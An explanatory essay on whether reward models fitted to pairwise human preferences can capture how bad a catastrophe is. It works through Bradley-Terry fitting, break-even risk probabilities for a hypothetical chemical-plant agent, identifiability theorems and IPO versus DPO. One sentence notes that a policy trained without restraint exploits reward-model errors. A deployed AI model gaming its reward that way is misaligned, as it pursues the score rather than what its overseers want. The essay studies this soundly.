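# Can reward models trained on pairwise preferences represent how bad a catastrophe is?

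## How comparisons become scores, and why the size of a score matters

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply to a question, and outputs one number, a score that estimates how good people would judge the behaviour to be. Developers build reward models for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as the clarity of an explanation or the tact of a refusal. They fit the reward model to human judgements and then use it to train a second model, the policy, which is the system people end up using. They adjust the policy's behaviour until it scores well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

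Raters usually see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that people often find this easier than giving marks and that their answers are more reliable. But a pick doesn't record how much better the winner was. If one option is a catastrophe, meaning here an outcome many orders of magnitude worse than an ordinary bad answer, the pick enters the dataset in the same form as a pick between a good joke and a stale one. A reward model fitted to such picks does produce numerical scores, which raises the question of whether the size of a score can match the size of the catastrophe.

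### From a pick to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model, called the policy, write responses to a set of prompts, score each response with the reward model, and change the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. During this last step, a KL penalty lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the model it started from, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and a policy trained to maximize its score without restraint will exploit the reward model's errors.

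Bradley and Terry published their statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep reinforcement learning in 2017 by having people choose between short clips of agents playing Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

Each record in a preference dataset holds a prompt, the response the rater chose and the response the rater rejected. Raters sometimes also report how much better one response is. *Lecture 8*, part of Lambert's course built on the textbook, describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, running from "A is far better" to "B is far better". Most developers reduce such answers to chosen and rejected before training the reward model. For Llama 2, Meta kept the grades and added a term to the training loss that required a larger score gap where the rater had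 reported a larger difference. It dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvements diminished at larger scale. So even when raters are asked for the size of a difference, and only on a coarse scale, that information is often discarded before training.

To turn picks into numbers, developers need an assumption about how the one relates to the other. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as the basis of the most common reward-model objective. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

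P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

The right side depends only on the score gap, rA − rB. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as the gap grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Response A gives the steps in order, and response B gives the same steps mixed with chat. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that about 73% of picks go to A. If B also omits rinsing the kettle afterwards and its score falls to −0.7, the gap is 2.2 and the prediction rises to about 90%. Adding 100 to both scores would change neither prediction, so a score of 1.5 has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses.

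The network finds its scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the picks. For one comparison the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected),

with the natural logarithm. At a gap of 1 in A's favour, a pick for A costs 0.31 and a pick for B costs 1.31. Widening the gap to 2.2 cuts the cost of an A pick to about 0.11 and raises the cost of a B pick to about 2.3. The best gap therefore depends on how often each kind of pick occurs. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. If 90 choose A, it is lowest at log(90/10), about 2.2. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the fitting in these terms: training adjusts the model's win probabilities until they line up with the win rates in the human data. In statistical language this is logistic regression on score differences.

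In practice, nobody asks 100 raters about each pair. A reward-modelling dataset typically has one comparison for every two responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest in which people compare the answers of rival chatbots. The Arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model, which is enough to estimate each model's score directly. A reward model has too few comparisons for this, so it pools them. It converts each response into a list of numerical features and learns a score from those features, so that single picks on many similar pairs substitute for many picks on one pair.

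Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions under which the formula is right. Each response has a fixed true value. Each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks the response that looks better. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead, so a gap of 1 predicts about 84% agreement, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry. The scale of the scores therefore depends on the assumed spread of opinion among raters. The derivation does not use money, lives or any other outside unit of value.

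### Order and size

Ordinal information is information about which of two options is better. Cardinal information is about how large one difference in value is relative to another. The finishing order of a race is ordinal. The finishing times add cardinal information, because they show whether the runner-up lost by a second or by an hour.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine comparing two candidate models on three prompts. Model B gives the better response on two of them because its spelling and style are tidier, while model A gives the better response on the third because it avoids a dangerous medical error. B leads by two to one if we count wins, but that count leaves out how much better each response is. If avoiding the medical error is worth 100 units and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A leads by 100 to 0.4. They define a cardinal score as one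 where a gap of 5 is worth exactly as much as five gaps of 1. Grades on a rating scale don't meet this definition, because a mark of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a mark of 1.

Bradley–Terry scores fall between ordinal and cardinal measures. A single pick is purely ordinal, but the fitted gap between two scores has a size, which comes from how often raters agree. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the true strength of preference these gaps capture. They generated artificial objects with random attributes, gave each a true value with a randomly weighted network, simulated raters' picks and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. The fitted gaps correlated with the true gaps clearly better than chance, so the common claim that comparisons yield only a ranking is too strong. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the strength a model learns from comparisons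 can be weak and noisy, and that it depends on the model's assumptions holding. They also drew all their objects from one distribution and included no extreme outliers. The experiment therefore supports the scores over an ordinary range of better and worse, and a catastrophe lies far outside that range.

Sun and colleagues doubt that the size of a score matters for training. They argue that a reward model is meant to find good responses, so it only needs to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. Any transformation of the scores that preserves this order leaves the same response ranked first. They show that an ordinary classifier can also provide order consistency, without predicting how often raters will agree.

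For some uses, only the order of the scores matters. If a system writes sixteen finished answers and keeps the one with the top score, stretching or squashing the scores without changing their order does not change which answer it keeps. Kaufmann and colleagues agree that order is also enough for any task without chance, because the best policy then depends only on how the outcomes rank. They argue that order is not enough when an action can have more than one outcome. Their opening example is an AI system that must choose between a risky action, which is usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is reliably mediocre. Knowing that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats catastrophic does not settle that choice.

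### The break-even probability

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximise expected reward, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. This has the same form as expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry treats as the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. In the best-known argument for the theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1947 that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some numerical utility. Lambert points out in a lecture that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single number, although real raters' preferences shift over time and with the framing of the question, and so satisfy hardly any of the axioms. This is a reason to doubt that there is one true utility to find, but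 the policy is still trained to maximise the expected value of the fitted number.

Suppose an AI agent runs a chemical plant after an unexplained shutdown. It can restart the plant at once, which usually saves a day's production and with probability p causes a lethal release of gas. Or it can wait for an inspection, which is safe and costs the day. Write r_good for the score of a successful early restart, r_safe for the score of waiting, and r_cat for the score of the release. The agent restarts at once if

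(1 − p) × r_good + p × r_cat > r_safe.

Collecting the terms in p gives r_good − r_safe > p × (r_good − r_cat), and therefore

p < (r_good − r_safe) / (r_good − r_cat).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Below it the agent takes the risk, and above it the agent waits.

If r_good is 3 and r_safe is 2, and the reward model scores the release at −10, the break-even probability is 1/13, about 7.7%. Lowering the release's score to −1,000,000 reduces that probability to 1/1,000,003, about one in a million.

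| Score of the catastrophe | Rank among the three outcomes | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | last | 7.7% |
| −100 | last | 0.97% |
| −1,000 | last | 0.1% |
| −1,000,000 | last | 0.0001% |

Every row has the same ranking, so all four scores would get the same mark on a test that counted only how often the reward model prefers the better of two outcomes, yet they would lead agents to behave very differently. Faced with a 1% chance of a release, an agent with the first score restarts, because restarting averages 2.87 and waiting scores 2. With the last score, restarting averages about −9,997, so the agent waits. Once the catastrophe's score is large, the risk the agent will accept is roughly inversely proportional to the size of that score, so an agent whose score is a thousand times too mild will accept about a thousand times more risk than it should.

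Repetition makes this worse. An agent that accepts a 1% risk of disaster in each of 100 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. A penalty can also be too large. An agent that scores a merely embarrassing mistake at −1,000,000 would refuse nearly all useful work, since almost any task carries a one-in-a-million chance of embarrassment.

The formula depends only on the ratios of gaps between scores. Doubling all three scores to 6, 4 and −20 gives 2/26, which is still 1/13, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the result either. With a score of −10 for the release, the step from waiting down to the release is 12 times as large as the step from waiting up to a successful restart. With a score of −1,000,000, it is about a million times as large. Cardinal information consists of such ratios, and they give a definite meaning to the phrase "how bad a catastrophe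 is".

Doctors have used the same arithmetic for decades. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a physician should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Waiting for the inspection corresponds to treatment. Its net benefit B is 12 if a release was coming and its net harm H is 1 if none was, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 12), or 1/13. Clinicians take benefits and harms from the best evidence in the literature, whereas an RLHF agent takes them from a network fitted to picks.

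A small change at the bottom of the scale can reverse a decision. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an AI assistant that chooses among three answers. The first always leads to a neutral outcome and has an expected reward of 1. The second has a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of a bad one, for an expected reward of 7. The third has a 95% chance of the best outcome and a 5% chance of the worst, for an expected reward of 4.5. These figures fit rewards of 10 for the best outcome, 1 for the neutral one, −20 for the bad one and −100 for the worst. The assistant therefore picks the second answer. The paper then supposes that the agent does not bear losses beyond a limit, so no reward can fall below −10. The expected rewards become 1, 8 and 9, and the assistant picks the third answer, although the probabilities have not changed.

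The floor in that example gives the bad outcome and the worst one the same score, but the reversal would happen even if the scores ranked them correctly. With scores of −10 and −11, the extreme answer would still come out ahead, by 8.95 to 8.

### Three questions about one number

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward by hand. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. A designer worried about frozen pipes could add a penalty of any size. RLHF instead fits the reward to comparisons, so nobody sets the size of a penalty directly. The calculations above also score outcomes, while a chatbot's reward model scores responses, a difference that matters once policy training begins. Whether a reward model represents how bad a catastrophe is therefore depends on the answers to three questions.

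- Can the data reveal the magnitude? Raters would have to choose differently when the catastrophe is worth −1,000,000 than when it is worth −10, and yet they would reject either one practically every time.
- Does the fitted score hold it? Even if the picks contained the right ratio, a network trained on a limited set of everyday comparisons would have to reproduce that ratio for an outcome it had seldom or never seen.
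- Does training use it? The policy would have to become more careful in proportion to the score, while the KL penalty holds it near the model it started from.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Even if raters conveyed the ratio perfectly, a network could still produce scores that understate it. And if a policy's training cuts every score off at −10, a correct score of −1,000,000 has the same effect as a score of −10.

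## What comparisons can reveal in principle

If raters would reject a catastrophe almost every time whether its value was −10 or −1,000,000, it is hard to see how their choices could show which value is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of data would differ for each value the quantity could take. If two values would produce the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart, and hiring more raters doesn't help.

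Two published results reach different but compatible conclusions about what comparisons can reveal, because they assume different raters. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assume a rater who sometimes picks the worse option. They prove that comparisons can determine a reward function almost completely, including the sizes of its rewards. Whitfill and Slocum assume a rater who never picks the worse option, and prove that no algorithm can reliably find the best model from that rater's comparisons, because those comparisons don't reveal the sizes of the rewards. Researchers work with both assumptions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), for example, describes one method for learning from noisy picks that follow the Bradley–Terry model and another for picks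 without noise.

### Order without mistakes

Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps. Each step earns a reward, and the return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ. A chatbot's reply is a run of one step. For any kind of data, they ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data as the true reward function. Even an ideal learner could end up with any of these functions. This ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same decisions. For the agent at the chemical plant, that means they all give the same break-even probability.

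If a rater always picks the run with the higher return, Theorem 3.10 limits how much the picks leave undetermined about the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes a pick, but this is harmless because the break-even probability depends only on ratios of gaps. In some environments, however, the picks also stay the same under any change of rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which the first step earns a positive reward and every later step earns nothing. The picks are the same whether the first step is worth 1 or 1,000,000. Likewise, if the first step is a disaster, the picks are the same whether its reward is −10 or −1,000,000.

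In a fixed environment, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examine contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they give only an ordering, which is not enough to find the best policy when an action's outcome is uncertain.

In other environments, the order of preferences determines more about the rewards. Their second example has a single state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as taking the second action once. A rater who is indifferent between the two has fixed the ratio of the rewards, leaving only a common multiplier undetermined. Something similar could work at the plant if losses add up from day to day. A rater who would rather lose 500 days' production than have one gas release, but would rather have one release than lose 2,000 days, has placed the release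 between 500 and 2,000 lost days. This works without noise or probability because the rater is ranking bundles of losses. Raters in RLHF usually compare one reply with another, so they seldom have to weigh one dangerous reply against 500 dull ones.

Noiseless comparisons can also reveal more than order when raters judge by what they expect to happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider raters who see only the beginning of a run. A person who cares only about winning may prefer a chess game that breaks off after the capture of the opponent's queen, because a win has become more likely. Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function represents the rater's preferences between gambles, and that the rater ranks partial runs by the gambles over possible futures that those runs lead to. They prove that the noiseless order over partial runs then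 determines the preferences between gambles, even if the rater's beliefs about the future are wrong. But the proof requires an order over partial runs of every length, which is far more than any preference dataset contains.

Raters can also compare gambles. Under Theorem 3.12, if they choose between lotteries over complete runs as expected utility theory prescribes, their choices fix the reward function up to a positive multiplier, certain shaping terms, and the rewards of steps that can never occur. Shaping terms cancel out over a run. For example, one might give the plant agent 5 points for booking an inspection and take them back, adjusted for discounting, once the inspection is over. The run's total return stays the same, so no preference changes. All the reward functions that fit the choices therefore give the same break-even probability. If a rater is indifferent between waiting and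 a restart with a 1 in 13 chance of a release, that probability is 1 in 13.

Kaufmann and colleagues mention that raters can also rank the comparisons themselves by strength, judging for instance that the step from A to B is bigger than the step from C to D. Under reasonable assumptions, this ranking determines the scores up to a linear transformation. Bundles, gambles and rankings of differences all require the rater to weigh one gap against another, which a single pick between two replies does not.

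### Why mistakes carry information

When two parcels are compared on a pan balance in still air, the pan with the heavier parcel goes down, whether the difference is a gram or a kilogram. If gusts of wind sometimes push the wrong pan down, they will often reverse a difference of a gram but only rarely one of a kilogram. You could then work out the difference in weight by repeating the weighing many times and counting the wrong results, provided you knew how strong and how frequent the gusts were.

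Skalse and colleagues model a rater's mistakes in this way, with what they call Boltzmann noise. If two runs have returns G1 and G2, the probability that the rater picks the first is

P = exp(β × G1) / (exp(β × G1) + exp(β × G2)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with one added parameter, β, which controls how consistent the rater is. The rater rarely makes mistakes when β is large and picks almost at random when β is close to zero.

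Theorem 3.8 concerns comparisons between fragments of runs, and its proof takes only a few lines. Compare a fragment that consists of one step with an empty fragment in which nothing happens. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so the reward R of the single step is the only unknown in the formula. Solving for it gives

R = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P)).

If β is 1 and raters prefer the step to nothing 90% of the time, the step is worth log(9), or about 2.2. Repeating this for every possible step recovers the whole reward function, including the magnitudes of the rewards. In Theorem 3.9, raters compare only complete runs from a starting state, so no empty run marks zero. Their choices still determine every difference in return, and therefore the reward function up to shaping terms. Under either theorem, any remaining ambiguity in the reward function doesn't affect the plant agent's break-even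 probability, as long as the plant's outcomes are among those that raters compared.

In the earlier plant example, a successful restart scores 3, waiting scores 2 and a gas release scores −10. With β at 1, raters prefer the successful restart to waiting about 73% of the time, and they prefer the release to waiting about 6 times in a million. The formula turns these frequencies into gaps of 1 and 12, which give the correct break-even probability of 1/13. Raters who never made mistakes would produce frequencies of 100% and 0%, which are consistent with any break-even probability. Skalse and colleagues note that the noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than the noiseless ones, because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the difference.

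They also warn that the result relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise", and on infinite data, so that each frequency is known exactly. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal cardinal information. For example, if a rater picks the worse option 10% of the time regardless of how much worse it is, they pick the better option 90% of the time in every pair, and the frequencies show only how the rater ranks the options.

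These theorems do not determine the rewards of steps that cannot occur in the environment where raters made their comparisons. If raters judged the plant agent in a simulator where gas cannot leak, even unlimited comparisons would not constrain the score of a gas release. Skalse and colleagues note that when a learned reward function is used in an environment with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendencies when extrapolating.

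### A proof that wins and losses are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer who has preferences over whole models, where a model assigns probabilities to responses for every prompt. These preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and they imply preferences between responses to each prompt. One response is better than another if the developer prefers the model that results from swapping it in and changing nothing else. The dataset consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. They prove (Theorem 4.1) that no algorithm given only such a dataset can return the most preferred model for every possible preference and every feasible set of models, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

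The proof uses only two prompts and two models. In the first prompt, a plant operator asks whether to restart after an unexplained shutdown. In the second, someone asks how to descale a kettle. The cautious model always tells the operator to wait for an inspection, but its kettle instructions are untidy. The tidy model writes neat kettle instructions, but once in 10,000 times it gives the operator the dangerous advice to restart at once. Two developers both value neat instructions at 1 but disagree about how bad the dangerous advice is.

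| | Loss from dangerous advice | Expected loss with the tidy model | Gain from neat instructions | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | Tidy |
| Second developer | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | Cautious |

Both developers prefer the advice to wait on the first prompt and neat instructions on the second, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm that doesn't choose at random would therefore return the same model to both. The first developer wants the tidy model and the second wants the cautious one, so one of them would get the wrong model. An algorithm that chose at random would sometimes give each developer the wrong model, so no algorithm can always return the one a developer wants.

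Both developers in this version think the dangerous advice is far worse than untidy writing, so a general sense that safety matters more than style would not determine the choice. The choice depends on whether the loss is above or below 10,000, which the comparisons don't reveal.

The theorem allows a developer to train a model that does well on both prompts, but only if such a model is feasible. Whitfill and Slocum count a model as feasible if the given network can represent it while staying close to the model that training started from. They also report following 100 validation examples through a training run. The loss ended higher than it began on 27 of them, so training was improving some answers at the expense of others.

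The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that an algorithm must fail for some developer and some set of models, but not how often this happens. If one model is better than the others on every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. A developer could also add outside information, such as an engineer's estimate of the harm from a release. The estimate of the catastrophe's size would then come from the engineer rather than from the raters' choices.

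Gambles would not necessarily help the algorithm either. In Whitfill and Slocum's setting, the preferences on each prompt cover gambles between responses as well as single responses. The two developers agree about all of these, since each wants the highest possible chance of the better response on either prompt. A companion result, Theorem A.2, explains why this agreement is not enough. A developer's preferences stay the same if we add a different constant to the scores on each prompt, but any multiplier has to be the same for all prompts. Choices within one prompt cannot determine the size of its multiplier relative to another prompt's, whereas the lotteries in Theorem 3.12 can, because they range over all the runs at once. A preference dataset compares two responses to the same prompt, so any common unit it contains across prompts has to come from the noise.

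### What the Bradley–Terry reply requires

Theorem 4.1 assumes noiseless labels, meaning that each record shows which response is truly better. A defender of reward models can reply that real raters make mistakes, and that the frequency of those mistakes contains the missing information. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they make fewer mistakes comparing dangerous advice with safe advice when the difference is worth 1,000,000 than when it is worth 1,000. The two developers would then have different datasets, at least with unlimited data, and the proof would fail. The reply is logically correct, but Whitfill and Slocum reject it because they doubt that raters' choices in practice meet the conditions it needs.

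The reply requires repeated sampling, because estimating how often a response wins takes many picks on the same pair. Even 100 picks give only a rough estimate. If 73 of them go to the same response, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 64% to 82%, which corresponds to a reward gap between 0.6 and 1.5. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets rarely have more than one pick per pair, so the gap sizes a reward model recovers depend on whether the network pools data from the right pairs.

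Raters must also sometimes choose the worse option. If they never disagree about a pair, their choices show which option is worse but not by how much. Intermediate options can supply this disagreement. For example, raters might never prefer a gas release to a lost day, but disagree about whether a lost day is worse than a damaged pump, whether a damaged pump is worse than a minor injury, and so on up to the release. Adding these small gaps would then give the size of the large one. Two items' scores are comparable only if chains of preferences connect the items in both directions.

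The noise must also follow the assumed law, and a modest error in that law can change the inferred gaps enormously. Suppose we know exactly that raters prefer a successful restart to waiting 73% of the time, and prefer waiting to a release 99.9999% of the time. The gap we infer from each frequency still depends on the noise distribution we assume. The table gives the results for three bell-shaped distributions. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than the other two, so it makes very large errors of judgement more likely.

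| Assumed noise | Gap at 73% | Gap at 99.9999% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 4.75 | 11.4% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 0.99 | 13.8 | 6.7% |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 318,310 | 0.0003% |

The same picks are consistent with an agent that accepts an 11% risk of a lethal release and with one that accepts a risk of 3 in a million. More data on these two pairs would not distinguish the two agents, since the frequencies are already exact.

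Comparisons of other pairs could help to choose between the curves. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. The normal curve predicts 89% and the Cauchy curve 84%. Several thousand picks would distinguish the logistic prediction from the normal one. But a curve that fits well in this range may still be wrong at 99.9999%, where the size of a catastrophe would appear.

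Several researchers doubt that any simple law describes human choices. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) warns that performance may drop substantially when people do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, face the same difficulty in inferring rewards from demonstrations rather than comparisons. They argue that every realistic model of human behaviour will contain some error, so the important question is whether a small error in the model causes a small or a large error in the inferred reward. The table suggests that the error in the reward would be very large when the badness of a catastrophe is inferred from rare mistakes.

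A developer doesn't have to assume a particular curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) fits the curve together with the policy, and requires only that the probability of picking an option never falls as the gap in its favour grows. This can still preserve information about size. If the same rising curve applies to every pair, a higher frequency always means a larger gap, so the frequencies rank the gaps whatever the curve's shape. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this kind of ranking as sufficient under reasonable assumptions. To use it for a catastrophe, the developer would need many outcomes of intermediate severity, close enough together for raters to disagree about each neighbouring pair.

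Even then, the same curve has to hold on every prompt. Suppose the better answer is worth 2 more than the worse one on the kettle prompt, where β is 1, and 4 more on the plant prompt, where raters are less sure and β is 0.5. Raters pick the better answer 88% of the time on both prompts, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives both a gap of 2, although the true gap is twice as large on the plant prompt. Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so their picks on each prompt fit the formula perfectly, and the error would not show up in more data of this kind.

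## Why unanimous choices leave the size of a gap unknown

The theorem that recovers magnitudes from raters' mistakes requires the exact frequency of those mistakes. But when one option is a lethal gas release, the dataset may contain no mistakes, because nearly everyone prefers any ordinary outcome to a release. The developer then has to fit a score gap to identical choices.

### What a thousand identical picks show

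Suppose 1,000 raters compare waiting for an inspection with a gas release, and all of them choose waiting. If the gap between the two scores is g, the Bradley–Terry model gives each rater a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g)) of making that choice. Multiplying these probabilities together and taking the logarithm gives the log-likelihood, which for n raters is

log-likelihood = −n × log(1 + exp(−g)).

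Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the g that makes the log-likelihood as large as possible. A larger g always makes exp(−g) smaller, which moves the log-likelihood closer to zero without reaching it, so the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. The same would happen with an untidy reply that all 1,000 raters rejected.

The picks do rule out small gaps. In the table below, a successful restart scores 1 more than waiting, as in the earlier plant example, so the break-even probability is 1/(1 + g).

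| Gap between waiting and release | Chance that all 1,000 raters choose waiting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 76 million | 20% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 16.7% |
| 6.9 | 37% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 99.9998% | 4.8% |
| 20,000 | 100%, to thousands of decimal places | 0.005% |

Unanimous picks from n raters are very unlikely if the reward gap is far below log n, which is 6.9 for 1,000 raters. At a gap of 6.9, the model predicts about one dissenting pick in 1,000, so unanimity is unsurprising. All gaps far above that fit the picks almost perfectly. Raising the gap from 20 to 20,000 increases the log-likelihood by about two millionths, yet it cuts the risk an agent will accept by a factor of nearly 1,000.

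Hiring more raters raises the boundary very slowly. It is 13.8 with a million unanimous raters and 20.7 with a billion. To rule out gaps below 1,000, a developer would need at least 10^434 unanimous raters.

A single mistaken pick makes the best gap finite, but no more informative. If 999 raters choose waiting and one clicks the wrong button, the best gap is log(999), or 6.9, which measures how often people misclick. If raters misclick once in every 100 picks whatever they are comparing, the best gap is log(99), or 4.6, for any catastrophe, however large.

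Preference data usually include only one pick per pair, so almost every pair is trivially unanimous. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) warn that a response 80% of people prefer can easily look like one everybody prefers. With three picks per pair, all three favor that response 51% of the time. Pooling similar pairs makes up for this on kettle questions, because raters disagree about some of those pairs. It doesn't help with a gas release, because raters reject the dangerous option in the similar pairs too.

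### How training arrives at a number

A trained reward model gives the release a finite score, so something other than the raters' choices must determine it. Training reduces the loss through many small adjustments, each proportional to the slope of the loss. For a unanimous pair with gap g, the slope that widens the gap has size 1 − σ(g), where σ(g) is the probability the model gives to the raters' choice and 1 − σ(g) is the probability it gives to the option they rejected. The slope's size is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.1 at 2.2, 0.001 at 6.9 and two billionths at 20.

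If training could adjust the gap directly, with a step size of 1, it would need about 1,000 steps to reach a gap of 6.9, a million to reach 13.8 and 485 million to reach 20. Each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last. In this region, called saturation, choices are so nearly unanimous that a larger gap hardly changes the predicted choice. A developer who stops training early gets whatever gap the model has reached by then.

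Developers also regularise reward models by adding a penalty for large scores or large network weights. Suppose the developer adds half the square of the gap to the total loss on the 1,000 picks. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 5.2, which gives a break-even probability of 16%. With the same picks and a penalty 100 times weaker, it is lowest at a gap of 9.3, which gives 9.7%.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues similarly explain that reward models avoid infinite scores in practice because they underfit the picks, and that regularisation is an important part of training them. They regard the underfitting as useful because it keeps the trained policy close to its starting point. But it also means the size of a saturated gap comes from the model's failure to fit the data completely.

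The network computes every score from features that many responses share, so it can't widen one gap without moving others, and the release gets a score similar to those of other responses with similar features. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions on the true preferences, the gaps a neural network learns converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. However, their bound on the error in a gap contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater picks a given response. This factor is about 5 when 73% of raters agree, 1,000 when 99.9% do, and a million when 99.9999% do. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

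The Bradley–Terry formula puts no limit on the scores that go into it, although its output, the predicted probability of a pick, always lies between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the last layer multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights and adds up the results. This sum can be any real number, including −1,000,000. The range of scores is limited in practice because training usually starts with small random weights, which give scores of around 1 in size if the features are of that size too, and the shrinking slope then keeps training from moving them very far. Some developers also clip scores before training the policy.

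### Keeping the fit finite

Infinite gaps cause practical trouble even for developers who have no interest in catastrophes. Under a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(score / τ).

With a gap of 5 and τ at 1, training makes the worse response about 148 times less likely, relative to the better one, than it was at the start. With τ at 10, the worse response becomes only 1.6 times less likely. With an infinite gap, its probability is zero whatever τ is, so the KL penalty has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that direct preference optimisation (DPO) is especially prone to this problem because it trains the policy on the picks directly, without an underfitted reward model to protect against it.

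A probability of zero is a good result for a reply that would kill someone, but a harmless reply that lost its only comparison also gets zero. A probability of zero also doesn't determine what the plant agent should do, because the agent never chooses a release directly. It chooses whether to restart, and restarting carries a small chance of a release. If the gap were infinite, the break-even probability would be zero, and the agent would never restart without an inspection.

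Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to converting win rates into log-odds. Raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the gap, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. They think this may be undesirable, and for ordinary replies it probably is. But only win rates near 100% could contain information about the size of a catastrophe.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the frequency itself in place of the log-odds. A response's reward is the probability that it beats a random alternative, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. To train the policy, they measure on a logarithmic scale how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, and penalise any departure from a target of 1/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, the target is 5 for every pair in the dataset, whether the rejected response has a spelling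 mistake or causes a gas release.

This restores the effect of the KL penalty. If one of two equally likely responses always wins, the best policy under IPO chooses it 62% of the time when τ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when τ is 0.1, while DPO chooses it 100% of the time either way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test language models, but they trained policies with both methods on three abstract options, with one preference recorded for each pair. DPO put all its probability on the winning option at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near its starting point when the penalty was strong.

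IPO's reward measures severity less well than an underfitted Bradley–Terry score. Suppose raters prefer a successful restart to waiting 73% of the time, always prefer either to a release, and the random alternative is equally likely to be any of the three outcomes. If an outcome's tie with itself counts as half a win, a successful restart has a reward of 0.74, waiting 0.59 and the release 0.17. Using these rewards as the outcomes' scores would give a break-even probability of a release of 27%, whether the release killed one person or a thousand.

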